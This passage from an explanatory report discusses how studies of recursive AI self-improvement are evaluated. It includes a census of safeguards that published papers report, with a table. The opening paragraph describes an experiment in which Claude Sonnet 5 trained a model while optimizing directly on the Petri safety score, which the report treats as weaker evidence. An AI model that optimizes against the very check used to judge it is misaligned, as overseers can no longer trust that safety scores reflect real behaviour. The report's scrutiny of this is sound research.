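In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But this time Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing the model's Petri score, so Petri was part of the visible set. The 65% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the Petri results from the main study.

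### How often published studies use these safeguards

The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng covers papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and were posted to one preprint server up to October 17, 2026. It found 114 that tested a working improvement loop, and 90 of these described their own system as self-improving. A language model did most of the initial coding. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader settled the disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of 177 cases. One of the sampled papers later proved ineligible.

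| Safeguard | All 90 self-described papers | Human-checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 (90%) | 83% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 (60%) | 41% |
| Independent scores at several points in the search | 39 (43%) | 45% |
| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 (37%) | 34% |
| Two or more full reruns with independent scores | 20 (22%) | 14% |
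| A negative control, such as shuffled feedback | 17 (19%) | 28% |
| A promotion rule that allows for noise | 17 (19%) | 14% |

The sample includes seven papers that don't describe their own system as self-improving, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The sample still suggests that the 60% figure for properly separate test tasks is too high, since the share was 45% among the sampled papers that do describe their system that way. The table has no row for log audits, which were not among the census's main measures.

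Only 10 of the 90 papers report both visible and independent scores for the same rounds, which a reader needs to see an optimism gap develop. Of all 114 papers, 24 report gains that carried over only partly or not at all. Most papers don't provide the figures needed to check this, so the count can't be used to estimate how often gains fail to carry over.

The claim that a system has become better at making improvements has the least evidence. Testing it requires giving the old and new research policies the same starting system and budget. Otherwise, the new policy may look better only because it started from a system that was easier to improve. Of the 26 papers that make this claim, four report such a test. In one of them, on a system called MetaRSI, the original policy added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

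Researchers may have used some of the safeguards counted as missing, since the census records only what they reported. It also leaves out similar work that doesn't use the phrase. Papers posted since the start of September use separate test tasks more often than earlier papers do (66% against 46%), but there are only 26 earlier papers, so the difference could be due to chance.
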